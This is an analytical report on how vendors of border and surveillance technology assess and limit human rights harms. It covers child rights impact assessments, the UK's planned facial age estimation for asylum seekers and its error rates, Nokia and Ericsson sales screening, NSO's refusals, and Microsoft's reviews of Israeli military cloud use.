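Under Article 3 of the Convention, a child's best interests must be a primary consideration in any official action that concerns the child. Article 12 gives children the right to express their views on matters that affect them and to have those views given due weight. Article 16 protects their privacy. Article 9 restricts separation from their parents, and Article 37 allows detention only as a last resort and for the shortest appropriate time. Adults also have rights to liberty and privacy, but immigration officers have no general duty to treat an adult's interests as a primary consideration.

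Article 2(2) of the Convention on the Rights of the Child protects children from punishment for what their parents are or do, and a general assessment could easily overlook it. Suppose an app like Elite shows officers a man's address. The assessors check whether the address is accurate, whether officers have grounds to arrest him and whether he can contest the result. His eight-year-old daughter, a citizen, is not in the data. Even if the app works perfectly, she could come home from school to an empty flat. Assessors who start from the Convention rather than the database have to ask who else lives at the address. Showing officers a note that a child lives there could help, but it would put more children into an enforcement database, so assessors would also have to weigh her privacy against her need for care.

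Tools that trace unaccompanied children, or the relatives who offer to take them in, can serve both child welfare and immigration enforcement. An agency may need a sponsor's address to check on a child, but the same address could lead officers to an undocumented relative. If relatives expect this, some will not come forward, and the child will remain in a shelter. The main concern with fingerprints and face images is that agencies may keep them into a child's adulthood and use them for purposes nobody mentioned at the time. A child can hardly refuse to give them at a border. Police face recognition affects even more children, because a camera that scans a shopping street also scans every child on it.

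In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, the expert body that monitors the Convention on the Rights of the Child, applied the treaty to digital technology in its General Comment 25. The committee asked states to require companies to assess their effects on children and publish the results. It also opposed routine or indiscriminate digital surveillance of children. General comments are authoritative interpretations but are not binding. BSR, a responsible-business consultancy, has pointed out that General Comment 25 contains no method for carrying out the assessments.

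### The method, stage by stage

UNICEF, the UN children's agency, offers a method for assessing child rights impacts in its D-CRIA Toolbox. According to UNICEF's *Assessing child rights impacts in relation to the digital environment*, the toolbox has six parts and is for any company that develops, deploys or uses digital technology, including AI. The main part is a spreadsheet with reference material, steps for assessors to fill in, and automatic outputs. Assessors new to the subject can start with UNICEF's *Quick Start Guide*, then read the longer guidance before opening the spreadsheet. UNICEF engaged BSR in 2023 to help develop the tool, and BSR's *Protecting Children in the Digital Environment* describes the method as based on the steps in the Guiding Principles.

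A vendor of border software could use the toolbox without changes. But UNICEF's companion tools are for online games, digital marketing and mobile operators, where the child is usually a customer or part of an audience. When an officer uses an enforcement product, the child is its subject. A vendor would therefore have to spend less time on screen design and more on what the officer does after using the product.

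Governments have their own versions of these assessments. Scottish ministers must prepare a child rights and wellbeing impact assessment for new bills under a 2024 Act that brought the Convention into Scots law. The assessment also covers wellbeing, such as whether children are safe, healthy and included. In a January 2026 debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum and Immigration* (2026), Lord Meston, a crossbench peer, contrasted Scotland and Wales with England, which has not incorporated the Convention. The Scottish duty does not cover border technology bought by the UK government, because immigration remains a matter for the UK Parliament.

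The Home Office, the UK ministry for policing and immigration, has used a Department for Education template that no law requires it to follow. The UK government's *Illegal Migration Bill*, an assessment completed in July 2023, examines a law to detain and remove people who arrive without permission. Although it assesses legislation rather than a product, it covers age checks and phone searches and shows how each stage of an assessment can go well or badly.

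In the first stage, screening, officials describe the proposal and say whether it will affect anyone under 18 and whether it will affect some children more than others. The Home Office answered yes to both questions. A vendor would need to ask whether officers will use its product on children or on adults who have children. Under that test, few immigration tools would avoid a full assessment.

At the second stage, officials go through the Convention article by article. The Home Office found that new powers to search, seize and copy a child's phone engaged the right to privacy. It responded that officers would decide case by case and that an "appropriate adult" must attend any search of a child that goes beyond outer clothing. It also accepted that lifetime bans from settlement and citizenship might make children suffer for their parents' actions, contrary to Article 2(2). It said ministers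 could waive the bans, and argued that the bans could benefit children overall by deterring families from dangerous sea crossings.

The template also has sections for evidence, alternatives, changes made and children's views, and the Home Office's answers are thin. Under evidence, it cited no study and wrote only that it would keep children's welfare in mind as it implemented the law. Under children's views, it promised to work with advocacy groups. The third stage, which covers conclusions and monitoring, ends with the finding that the bill "will have a positive impact".

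The assessment's conclusion depends entirely on how many families the law would deter, and the Home Office gave no estimate. Deterrence is a legitimate consideration, since children do drown in the Channel, but a vendor could use the same reasoning to clear almost any product, by arguing that it helps prevent crime and that crime harms children. It is safer to record separately which children gain and which lose, with evidence for each group. The assessment also came too late. Ministers introduced the bill in March and, according to Parallel Parliament, told a questioner that the assessment would follow "in due course". It appeared in the month the bill became law.

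A useful finding is much more specific than "neutral" or "positive". For an age-checking tool, it might read: "The software overestimates the age of 16-year-old girls from some regions when the light is poor. Officers may send them to adult hotels as a result. The harm is severe and hard to undo. The product manager will block estimates from poor photographs before release and will report errors by region every quarter." Someone outside the company could later check whether each of those things happened.

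Consulting children takes more care than interviewing advocacy groups. Assessors should work through guardians, lawyers or youth organisations, use the child's own language, make clear that nothing said will affect the asylum claim, and report back on what changed. Others have reached such children, though vendors may object that they can't. Britain's borders inspector listened to young people who felt "disbelieved and dismissed", as quoted in an open letter in Human Rights Watch's *UK* (2026). GMIAU, an immigration advice charity in Manchester, gathered the experiences of children whom officials had sent to adult accommodation. Young adults who went through an age dispute a few years ago could also tell a vendor a great deal, at less risk to themselves.

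### Who has assessed enforcement products

Child rights impact assessments are still fairly rare among technology companies. *Child rights impact assessment* (2025), a journal article based on interviews with designers and a review of business practice, found many barriers and only partial use. The best practice came in response to data protection rules, and from telecommunications companies that UNICEF and others had lobbied. Border vendors face less pressure from lobbying because their customers are ministries, not the affected children. 5Rights Foundation's *Child rights impact assessment* urges companies and policymakers to assess early in the innovation process, which for a vendor would mean before it bids.

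The UK's age estimation tool is the best-documented enforcement case. A search found no child rights assessment of it from the vendor or the Home Office, though either could hold an unpublished one.

Agencies more often produce data protection assessments, which focus on the handling of personal information. Immigration Enforcement, the arm of the Home Office that carries out removals, has published one as a template in the Home Office's *Live facial recognition*. The Home Office withheld the assessments for its Strategic Facial Matching project. In December 2025 the UK's data protection regulator ruled that it could do so because the documents concerned policy still being developed (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2025)). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials considered children in that project.

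### Facial age estimation at the UK border

Many young people reach Britain without documents. When an immigration officer doubts that someone is under 18, the current rule lets officers treat the person as an adult without further inquiry only if two of them independently judge that appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" someone "significantly over 18". Otherwise, officers refer the person to a local authority, whose social workers can carry out a fuller assessment.

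The Home Office plans to give officers facial age estimation software in 2027. The software turns a photograph into numbers and compares them with patterns learned from faces of known age. It does not identify the person. The Home Office's public guide, *Facial age estimation* (2026), presents the estimate as extra information that officers can use to test their own judgement, and stresses that an officer will always make the decision. Officers who are satisfied that someone is a child would not use the software.

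Ministers moved quickly to procure facial age estimation once they had chosen it. In a July 2025 statement, recorded by UK Parliament, the government commissioned trials and thanked the scientists who had advised it on age assessment since 2021. It had disbanded their committee days earlier, according to *Asylum by Algorithm*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the committee, suspected that ministers closed it because "we would have been quite damning". In EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*, Cole said the official reason was that the members' expertise was too specialised, and he objected that the software interprets exactly the kind of biological changes they studied.

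The September 2025 tender, worth £1.3 million, was for an algorithm with "multiple use cases" (Home Office (2025)). The eventual contract was worth £322,000 over three years from June 2026. It went to Akhter Computers, with the German face recognition company Cognitec as subcontractor, according to Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments*. The open-ended tender is a problem for any assessment because a tool that is tolerable when it only prompts a social worker's visit may be dangerous when used in a police cell.

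### What the tests found

The Home Office tested seven age-estimation algorithms before it chose the technology. Lighthouse Reports obtained the internal report, dated April 2025, after the ministry had refused to release it. The testers used 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. Only about 500 people had photographs from their first encounter with officials, when questions about age normally arise. Those photographs were "routinely worse" than later ones of the same people. The testers could not tell whether poor estimates came from the photographs or from the effects of a hard journey on people's faces.

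Even the best system overestimated teenagers' ages. Its average estimate for a 17-year-old was over 18. Its errors for sub-Saharan African males were double those for other groups, and the average error for sub-Saharan African girls under 18 was 4.6 years. In 2025, sub-Saharan Africans were the largest group of asylum seekers whose age officials questioned.

It is unclear from the leaked report whether the best system was Cognitec's. But the US standards institute NIST publishes tests of Cognitec's software, and Lighthouse Reports analysed the results for 16-year-olds. The software classed more than a third of them as adults from well-lit immigration interview photographs, and more than two thirds from webcam pictures taken at US border posts. NIST (2026) describes the border images as often badly lit or taken at an angle, so they are the closer match for pictures taken at a port reception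 centre.

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that average errors and the gaps between groups were falling in newer age estimation algorithms. A child rights assessment should therefore use test results for the exact version on sale and repeat the test after every update.

### How many people near 18 would land on the wrong side

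The Home Office puts the error of the top systems at around 2.5 years for people aged 16 to 18. This is a mean absolute error, the average gap between estimated and true age in either direction. It can be converted into numbers of people by assuming that the errors form a bell curve centred on the true age. The curve's standard deviation, a measure of its spread, is then 2.5 × √(π/2), or about 3.1 years. The chance that the software places someone of age *a* at or above a threshold *T* is 1 − Φ((*T* − *a*)/3.1), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point.

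The formula gives about 37 percent for someone who turned 17 today when the threshold is 18. The table applies the formula to whole age groups, assuming birthdays are spread evenly through the year.

| Estimate that counts as adult | 16- and 17-year-olds classed as adults | 18- and 19-year-olds classed as children | 25-year-olds classed as children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 or over | 38% | 38% | 1% |
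| 21 or over | 10% | 73% | 8% |
| 25 or over | under 1% | 97% | 44% |

With a threshold of 18, the software would misjudge about 380 of every 1,000 children aged 16 or 17. Yoti, another vendor, reports a smaller average error of 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17, according to a briefing by POST, the UK Parliament's science office. By the same calculation, software with that error would still misjudge 280 of every 1,000, because so many 16- and 17-year-olds are within a year or so of the threshold.

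The table probably makes the technology look more accurate than it is. It assumes that the software is as likely to guess too low as too high, but the leaked tests show that it tends to guess too high. The formula predicts that 32 percent of 16-year-olds would be classified as adults. This is close to Cognitec's result with good photographs, but less than half its result with border photographs. The formula may also understate very large errors. At a threshold of 25, the lowest rate of false adult classifications in NIST's May results was 1.7 percent.

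Raising the threshold, or "challenge age", is the standard way to reduce the number of children classified as adults, and shops already use 25 for alcohol sales. It protects most children, but some groups benefit less than others. Lighthouse Reports calculated that, with Cognitec's software and a threshold of 18, a West African 16-year-old was more than twice as likely as an Eastern European one to be classified as an adult. A threshold of 24 greatly reduced these errors for both groups, but the West African child was then more than ten times as likely to be misclassified. Because the remaining errors fall on an increasingly narrow group, a vendor that reported only its overall error rate would hide this disparity.

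### Comparing the two mistakes

When officials treat a child as an adult, the child may have to share a bedroom with adult strangers and may face detention and removal. Context, a news site of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, interviewed a boy from central Africa whom it called Jean. Officials told him he was too tall to be 16, put his age at 26 and sent him to live with hundreds of adults. According to *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026), a child can also lose a local authority's duty to provide a home, a responsible adult at the asylum interview, and a more generous hearing of the claim. Officials usually make the decision before the child has a lawyer. The child cannot appeal and can only seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful.

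When officials treat an adult as a child, the main danger is to other children, who have rights under the same Convention and may end up sharing a foster home or classroom with the adult. The Home Office cited one pupil whom assessors later judged to be ten years older than he had claimed. It also reported that 47 percent of the 8,611 age disputes resolved between 2016 and March 2023 involved adults. False or mistaken claims are therefore common among disputed cases, but the figure does not measure how many of those adults harmed anyone.

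Officials already often mistake children for adults. Between July and December 2025 they judged 1,885 people to be adults, and later assessments found that 17 percent of them were children, according to Biometric Update's *UK migrant age assessment errors intensify debate over biometric age estimation*. That rate includes only the mistakes that someone caught. The borders inspector looked at 29 people whom officials had treated as adults and whose cases local authorities later decided. Twenty-two were children, as Jha notes, though people with a strong case are more likely to have it decided by a local authority.

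Under the Guiding Principles' tests of severity, wrongly treating a child as an adult is usually worse than wrongly treating an adult as a child. The harm to the child can be grave and begins the same day, and the child has to find help to reverse it. An adult wrongly accepted as a child goes to social workers, who may well notice the mistake. But the benefit of erring towards treating people as children shrinks as the age threshold rises. By the calculation above, raising it from 21 to 25 would spare about 100 of every 1,000 children aged 16 or 17 from being treated as adults, but send about 360 more of every 1,000 25-year-olds to children's services. Supervised housing reserved for disputed cases would reduce both harms, but software cannot provide it. Otifeh (2026) goes further and proposes making vulnerability, not age, the test for protection, so that protection would depend less on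 proving a date of birth.

How officers use the estimate matters as much as its accuracy. If everyone with an estimate under 25 had to be referred to a local authority, whatever officers thought, the software could only correct officers who had mistaken a child for an adult. This is the strongest argument for using it. If officers may also use a high estimate to confirm their doubts that someone is a child, it can push a borderline child into the adult system. The estimate is less independent of the officer's judgment than it seems, because a teenager who looks old to an officer is likely to get a high estimate too. The Home Office allows for a margin of error in its guide but sets no threshold and does not rule out using a high estimate as confirmation.

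### What the Home Office and Cognitec decided

The Home Office went ahead even though its testers had recorded the bias in April 2025, and in November it described early results as showing that the technology was "effective". It has since commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to review the trials. A minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) that it also let an earlier round of testing overrun, which delayed the contract. These are sensible steps for measuring accuracy, but accuracy tests can't determine where a child whose age is disputed should sleep or how the child can object.

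Ministers have been vague about a child rights assessment. In the January debate, Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, promised that "child impact assessments will be conducted" on wider asylum reforms. Baroness Lister, who had asked the question, replied that the UN committee expects them from the outset. In June an MP or peer asked the Home Office what assessment it had made of the tool's effect on vulnerable children. In its answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Age Assurance* (2026), the department cited no assessment and repeated that trained staff would make the final decision. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, a coalition of charities, accepts that the software might assist officers but wants a child rights assessment and independent validation before any deployment. Human Rights Watch and 62 other groups want the Home Office to halt its plans to use the software.

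Cognitec told Lighthouse Reports that it was "not allowed to comment" on the project. It added that its algorithm had low bias compared with others of similar accuracy, and that it was diversifying its training data. Both claims may be true, but they give little information about the risk to a 16-year-old from Ghana. Being a subcontractor does not remove Cognitec's responsibility, since its product would still be linked to the harm. The company could take several steps that an assessment would normally recommend, such as making the software reject poor photographs, show an age range instead of a single number, and refuse to return a result without a minimum safety margin. It could also negotiate the right to publish error rates from the border.

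There is still time for this, because officers are not yet using the software. In October 2026 the legal campaign group Foxglove was still pressing the Home Secretary to release the government's impact assessments of the plan (*Email Shabana Mahmood*, 2026).

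## Screening each sale before it is made

A vendor has the most control over how an agency will use its product before they sign a contract, when it can still change the terms or decline the sale. Sales screening is the vendor's internal review at that stage, and it ends in approval, approval with conditions or refusal. Finland's Nokia and Sweden's Ericsson have screened sales of mobile network equipment this way for years.

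Their main customers are phone companies, whose networks hold records of who called whom and where each phone was. Many governments also require these operators to let the police or intelligence services intercept calls. Both companies also sell directly to public authorities. In Ericsson's *Annual Report 2025*, the chief executive reported several new public safety agreements and planned to spend more on this kind of work, which includes national security and defence.

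### From questionnaire to decision

Nokia's screening starts with a questionnaire that sales staff must complete in the system they use to process deals. According to Nokia's *Human Rights* web page, the questions cover the country, the type of customer, and the product's intended use and technical features, and the answers determine whether the deal gets a closer look. It is unclear how many deals this covers, because the web page refers to "relevant sales" but Nokia's *Modern Slavery Statement 2025* (2026) refers to "all solution sales".

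The questionnaire relies on accurate answers, but a salesperson close to winning a contract has a reason to describe the intended use as harmless. Nokia also sells some equipment through other companies, so its staff may not know who the final user is. Sales staff have less influence over the country rating, which comes from an outside provider.

Ericsson calls its sales review the Sensitive Business process. It named country, technology, customer and purpose as the four main risk factors in *Business & Human Rights Resource Centre Survey Questions*, its answers to a non-profit that monitors companies. Nokia's questionnaire covers much the same factors. In a hypothetical sale of ordinary radio masts to a phone company in a repressive state, the concern would be mainly the country. If an interior ministry wanted to locate every phone at a demonstration, the customer, technology and purpose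 would raise concern in any country.

In one of Nokia's published cases, a phone company in an "extreme-risk" country wanted standard mobile equipment. Reviewers checked for non-standard interception or surveillance functions, found none, and let the sale proceed without escalating it. They accepted that the country was dangerous but concluded that the equipment offered no more scope for misuse than any other mobile network.

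That decision is hard to reconcile with Nokia's current human rights policy, published in December 2025. Nokia (2025) promises a senior-level review of sales in any country that independent experts consider high-risk. The phone company's case may be older than the policy, or senior staff may have taken part in the initial screening.

Country ratings can also miss the risks posed by a particular agency, which matters more for vendors of police and immigration software. A national rating averages over a country's courts, press and public bodies, so the United States and Britain would probably pass, whatever ICE or the Home Office planned to do with the product. A vendor that copied Nokia's method would need to let either the customer or the purpose trigger a full review, even when the country's rating is good.

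When a deal raises concerns, staff investigate further and can send it to a council of senior leaders, who approve or refuse it. In 2024 the council included members of the company's top management team, according to Nokia (2025). In its sustainability report for 2025, Nokia (2026) stated that human rights risk decides these cases, "rather than commercial considerations". Senior leaders have the authority to refuse a sale, as the UN Guiding Principles require, but they are also responsible for revenue. Nokia does not explain in these accounts whether its human rights staff can block a deal that the council wants.

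Under the policy, Nokia will not supply technology where it is "reasonably foreseeable" that customers will use it to limit political discourse, block legitimate speech or otherwise act against human rights standards. This test is close to the UN B-Tech project's question of whether a company knew, or should have known, of a risk. Taken literally, Nokia's test would rule out many sales to security agencies in repressive states.

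If the council approves a deal with conditions, Nokia can limit the permitted uses in the contract, require technical safeguards, and reopen the review if the project changes. It can also reduce the risk earlier, because product developers must complete their own questionnaire. In one case, developers separated a sensitive capability from the standard product so that Nokia could review requests for it before switching it on. A police software vendor could do the same with face search by leaving it out of the basic package.

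### A surveillance feature for a government network

In the published case closest to an enforcement sale, a government in an extreme-risk country wanted a private network for its own use, with an "enhanced surveillance feature". Staff escalated the request before the formal sales process began, and the questionnaire later flagged it again.

Reviewers asked whether the network could connect to public networks and whether the government could put the feature to other uses. The first question matters because connecting to the public network might expose anyone with a phone to the feature. On a closed network, it would presumably reach only people to whom the government had given access.

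Nokia approved the sale with conditions. The contract limited the scope of use, and any material change, such as an expansion of the project, would require a new review. Nokia said it combined these contractual restrictions with technical checks.

This is much better than an unconditional sale, and the reviewers asked sensible questions. But the re-review works only if Nokia learns of the change. The government could connect the networks itself or hire another company to do it, and would have little reason to report a breach of its own contract. Nokia does not identify the country, the agency or the feature, and does not mention inspections, usage records or a technical block on connecting to other networks. Without a safeguard like these, the condition depends heavily on the honesty of a government that Nokia itself rates in its highest-risk group.

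In another case, the surveillance was less obvious. A public authority in a high-risk country wanted to locate people who called the emergency services. Reviewers looked at who could see the data, how the authority would store it, what legal authorisation it had, and whether it could link a location to a named subscriber. They again approved the sale with conditions, drawing on safeguards from a similar project. Storage matters at least as much as purpose in such a case, because an ambulance crew needs a caller's location for only a few minutes, while the police could use a searchable archive of callers for years.

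### Leaving a country

Nokia also describes leaving an extreme-risk jurisdiction after political and human rights conditions there deteriorated. Staff raised the matter for review because of the company's monitoring of the country, input from outside groups and changes in how its customers operated, not because of a new sale. Senior leaders then approved a phased withdrawal, with support for affected employees and attention to how leaving might harm network users.

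A questionnaire tied to new deals would have missed this, because the customers already had their equipment. Ericsson also lets staff raise concerns about existing business when no sale is pending, for example after a report from a rights group or the outbreak of a war. Neither company's sales screening can reverse past deliveries, and Nokia does not say what happened to the installed networks. Ending service to an existing customer raises separate problems of contract and technical control.

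### What Nokia's figures show

Nokia has published the outcomes of the cases it investigated for several years, classifying each as "go", "go with conditions" or "no go". The figures below come from Nokia (2020), Nokia (2023) and its *Norwegian Transparency Act Statement financial year 2023* (2024).

| Year of cases | Go | Go with conditions | No go | Unexplained remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
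| 2019 | 71% | 21% | 6% | 2% |
| 2022 | 55% | 31% | 11% | 3% |
| 2023 | 63% | 33% | 4% | 0% |

Rounding could explain a gap of one percentage point, but not two or three, so some cases in 2019 and 2022 must have had some other status. Perhaps the customer withdrew or the review was still open.

Nokia attributed its higher refusal rate in 2022 to more cases from conflict areas. The rate fell to 4 percent in 2023, while the share approved with conditions rose slightly. In each of the three years, Nokia imposed conditions far more often than it refused a sale, so most of the process's direct effect on deals depends on whether those conditions work.

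Nokia's sustainability reports for 2024 and 2025 give no breakdown of outcomes where they describe the screening process. Ericsson gave no approval or refusal figures in its survey answers either, so the two companies' rates cannot be compared on this evidence.

Nokia also does not report how many cases its 2022 and 2023 percentages are based on. The 2023 figures are consistent with 27 cases (17 approvals, nine approvals with conditions and one refusal) or with 2,700 cases and 100 refusals. If the number of cases is small, the fall in the refusal rate from 11 to 4 percent could reflect two or three unusual deals rather than a change in how strict the reviewers were.

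### What the percentages leave out

Some risky sales never reach the reviewers. Staff who expect a refusal may drop a customer before filling in the questionnaire, or change the offer after a phone call with a colleague. Outside assessors found that Nokia's employees had dealt with many issues informally before the formal process began, according to an older version of Nokia's *Human Rights* page. The statistics may therefore understate the effect of screening that discourages bad proposals early.

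Other risky sales may go ahead because the questionnaire fails to flag them. These count as neither approvals nor refusals, so the record can look reassuring even when the questions are poor. It is also unclear whether Nokia counts deals that reviewers clear at the initial screening, like the one with the phone company. If it does, easy cases raise the share of approvals, and if it does not, the published figure overstates the share of refusals among all deals that raised a concern.

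A third of the 2023 cases ended in conditional approval, but Nokia does not report how many customers kept to the conditions. It rarely operates the networks it sells and has no direct contact with the people who use them. Its main way of learning that it may be causing or contributing to harm is an ethics helpline. In 2022 that helpline and its related channels received 1,033 concerns, of which Nokia classified one under human rights and 16 under privacy. The small number of these concerns is weak evidence that customers behaved well, because a person whose phone the police had tracked would have little reason to know that Nokia built the network or that it had a helpline.

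The percentages also cannot show what would have happened without the review. Sanctions, export controls or doubts about payment might have stopped some of the refused sales anyway, especially in conflict areas. A more useful figure would be the number of legal deals that the sales team wanted to make but the review refused. Nokia could publish it without naming any customers.

Each case also counts equally in these percentages, so a refusal to supply a small private network has the same weight as an approval that exposes millions of phone users to surveillance. The percentages therefore don't reflect severity, which is central to the Guiding Principles.

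### The Global Network Initiative's assessments

Outside assessors can see part of this hidden record. The Global Network Initiative (GNI) brings together technology companies, human rights groups, investors and academics around principles on privacy and freedom of expression. Every two to three years, a GNI-accredited assessor reviews each member company's policies and processes and a selection of real cases, and can ask for supporting evidence. The GNI's board then decides whether the company has made good-faith efforts to apply the principles, "with improvement over time".

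In 2019, Nokia became the first telecommunications equipment vendor to complete a Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessment. Foley Hoag, the law firm that later assessed Microsoft, carried out Nokia's second assessment, and the GNI board reached a positive finding in May 2022, according to Nokia's *Norwegian Transparency Act Statement 2023* (2023). Nokia has since reported another positive outcome, from an assessment by the firm AWO. AWO wrote that Nokia had "fostered a strong human rights culture" and that people across its commercial and technical teams were aware of the risks.

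The assessors see confidential cases, so their view is more useful than Nokia's own description. They also assess the company repeatedly, so a later assessor can check whether it fixed an earlier weakness. Nokia's internal auditors have examined the process too, which led the company to move more of the work into digital tools.

But the GNI judges effort and progress, not whether each approval was right. A company can pass even if one of its sales led to serious abuse, particularly if that sale was not among the cases selected for review. The GNI's principles cover privacy and expression, so its assessment would address wrongful arrest or deportation mainly as a consequence of surveillance. A vendor to ICE would need an assessment that covered those harms directly. Nokia also has a seat on the board that reviews the findings, so the credibility of the result depends partly on how the GNI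 handles conflicts of interest.

### Nokia and Russia's interception system

Russia's security service intercepts phone and internet traffic through a system called SORM. In March 2022 the *New York Times* reported, citing internal Nokia documents, that the company had spent years helping to connect SORM to the network of MTS, Russia's largest phone company. Nokia replied that it did not make, install or service SORM equipment. It said it supplied the standard interception functions that the law required operators to have, and that other companies made the equipment that connected to them.

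Both accounts could be largely true. An interception system needs an access point in the phone network, and one company can build the access point while another builds the system that uses it. Nokia's current policy makes a similar distinction. The company will supply "passive" interception functions that meet international standards to customers legally required to have them, but not "active" technology, which includes tools that store, process or analyse the intercepted data.

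That distinction keeps Nokia away from the most intrusive equipment, but it is based more on the product than on how the product is used. The same standard function carries different risks depending on whether a judge must approve each interception and the operator sees the order. In December 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia's system lacked adequate safeguards against abuse, partly because the authorities could intercept calls without showing the operator a warrant. After that ruling, a supplier could hardly be reassured by a legal obligation to connect to SORM, because the court had found the legal safeguards inadequate.

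Nokia's published cases and percentages do not show how it screened its work for MTS. Of its four questions about country, customer, use and technical features, the one about technical features would have favoured approval, while those about country and use would have weighed heavily against it. Nokia did not create Russian surveillance by supplying the access point, but helping to connect it after the 2015 ruling would support an argument that the company contributed to abuses, and not merely that its products were linked to them. Whether it did contribute would depend on what its engineers did and knew. The GNI's positive finding came about two months after the *Times* report, but the assessor had completed the work early that year, probably too soon to take the report into account.

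### Ericsson's conclusion about Gaza

Ericsson has supplied customers in Israel since 1997 and in the State of Palestine since 1998. It had about 80 local employees when it answered the Resource Centre's survey, none of them in Gaza. Ericsson reviewed its existing business because of the war in Gaza and identified staff safety as the most serious risk. It concluded that it was not causing, contributing to or directly linked to adverse impacts on the conflict.

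Ericsson gave two main reasons: mobile operators run the networks without its direct involvement, and outside events, such as a lack of power, caused the network failures it examined in Gaza. The second reason is persuasive for those failures, because a mast without electricity stops working regardless of who made it. The first is much weaker, because the operators' control of the networks mainly suggests that Ericsson did not contribute to harm and does not rule out a direct link to it. Ericsson also did not discuss whether any authority had used its customers' networks to monitor or locate people.

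Ericsson then cited its conclusion as the reason it had not spoken directly to people whom the network disruptions might have harmed. The Guiding Principles make consultation part of the assessment, so this reversed the order. Ericsson did speak to humanitarian organisations and followed reports from the media and civil society, but it published nothing specific about the measures it had taken. Direct contact with people in Gaza would have been difficult and possibly dangerous, but the company could practically have tested its view by interviewing Palestinian digital rights groups or network engineers.

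### A spyware company's refusals

Vendors of far more dangerous products also screen customers and report refusing some sales. NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the phone spyware Pegasus, reported in 2021 that it had rejected about 15 percent of potential new Pegasus sales over the previous year because of human rights concerns. It said it sold only to vetted state agencies, for use against terrorism and serious crime, and had ruled out sales to more than 55 countries.

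Within weeks, a group of news organisations reported that NSO's customers had used Pegasus against journalists and activists. The non-profit Forbidden Stories coordinated the reporting, and Amnesty International provided technical support. NSO disputed the findings. In November 2021 the US government put the company on a trade blacklist, saying that foreign governments had used its spyware to target such people.

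NSO's refusal rate was higher than any of the three that Nokia published, but its screening was not necessarily stricter. NSO counted potential Pegasus sales, while Nokia counted the cases it investigated. A spyware company also receives more requests that it ought to refuse, so a high rate may reflect who wants the product more than which customers the company approves. And one mistaken approval can outweigh many refusals if the customer hacks dozens of phones.

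A better measure of screening would count how many of a vendor's approved customers later abused the product, because those approvals are the errors that hurt people. Nokia's percentages and NSO's refusal rate both leave out these approvals.

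## Monitoring, suspension and withdrawal after the sale

After a sale, the vendor's ability to detect and stop abuse depends mostly on whose computers run the software and who holds the data. The contract matters too, but a ban on a particular use only helps if the vendor can find out about violations and respond to them.

### What a vendor can see and stop

Suppose a police force buys face search software under a contract that forbids using it on demonstrators. If the software runs on the force's own servers, the vendor sees none of the searches unless the force reports them. The vendor can withhold updates or refuse to renew the licence, but the installed copy may keep working for months. If the vendor hosts the software, every search passes through its machines, so it could spot an unusual pattern and block an account the same day.

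Cloud storage falls in between. The provider runs the machines, but the customer decides what data to store, may encrypt it, and usually has a contract that stops the provider from looking at it. The provider still knows how much storage the customer uses, in which country, and what other services it buys, because it needs this information for billing.

| Where the product runs | What the vendor can usually see | What the vendor can stop |
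|---|---|---|
| The agency's own servers | Support requests and whatever the agency reports | Updates, support and licence renewals |
| The vendor's general cloud | Amount, location and type of service, but not content | Single subscriptions or the whole account |
| An application the vendor hosts for the agency | Potentially every user and search, if the contract allows it | Single functions, single users or the whole application |
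| Another company's cloud | Little beyond licence and support records | The licence; the cloud provider controls the machines |

Technical limits work even when the vendor cannot see how an agency uses its software. The software can hide weak face matches, cap the number of searches per officer, or require a case number before each search. Officers can get round some of these limits, for instance by entering a false case number, but this takes effort and leaves a trace.

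That trace is usually in an audit log, which records what each user did and when. Investigators can use the log to establish that an officer looked up a former partner. But someone has to read it, and the agency that holds it may be the one whose conduct is in question. Logs are also much better for identifying officers who break the agency's rules than for identifying harmful rules. If an officer is ordered to map a whole neighbourhood, for example, the log will show only authorised use.

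Vendors can also write use restrictions into the contract if the customer accepts them. Fortune (2026) described a fight between the Pentagon and the AI developer Anthropic over whether Anthropic could set such restrictions.

### Microsoft's first review of its Israeli military customer

Microsoft supplies Israel's defence ministry with software, consulting, Azure storage and AI services such as translation. In early 2025 the *Guardian* and the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military had relied on this technology during its offensive in Gaza, and Microsoft employees raised concerns. The company reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm, which it did not name, to gather more facts.

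On 15 May, Microsoft (2025) announced that, after interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents, it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people or that the ministry had broken the company's terms of service. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. The finding therefore covered only part of the ministry's computing. Microsoft did not disclose which staff it had interviewed or how far it had relied on their word.

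On 6 August the *Guardian*, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call published a much more specific allegation, that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure. *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, a briefing supporting a shareholder proposal, summarises the details. The archive held roughly 200 million hours of calls, in a customised and separate area of Azure that included data centres in the Netherlands and Ireland. The reporters had internal Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. They alleged that some Microsoft engineers knew the data included raw intelligence, and that the military used it to choose targets.

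### The second review and the suspension

Nine days later Microsoft opened a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. On 25 September, before the review had finished, the company disabled some of the ministry's cloud storage and AI services. Its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the investigators had found evidence supporting "elements of" the *Guardian*'s reporting, including evidence of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services.

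Investigators worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, without opening the ministry's files. Investigators cannot tell from a storage bill that the files are phone calls, but a large bill for Dutch storage makes a source's description of a vast archive in a Dutch data centre more credible. Any cloud vendor could check its own records this way without breaking its promise to keep customers' data private.

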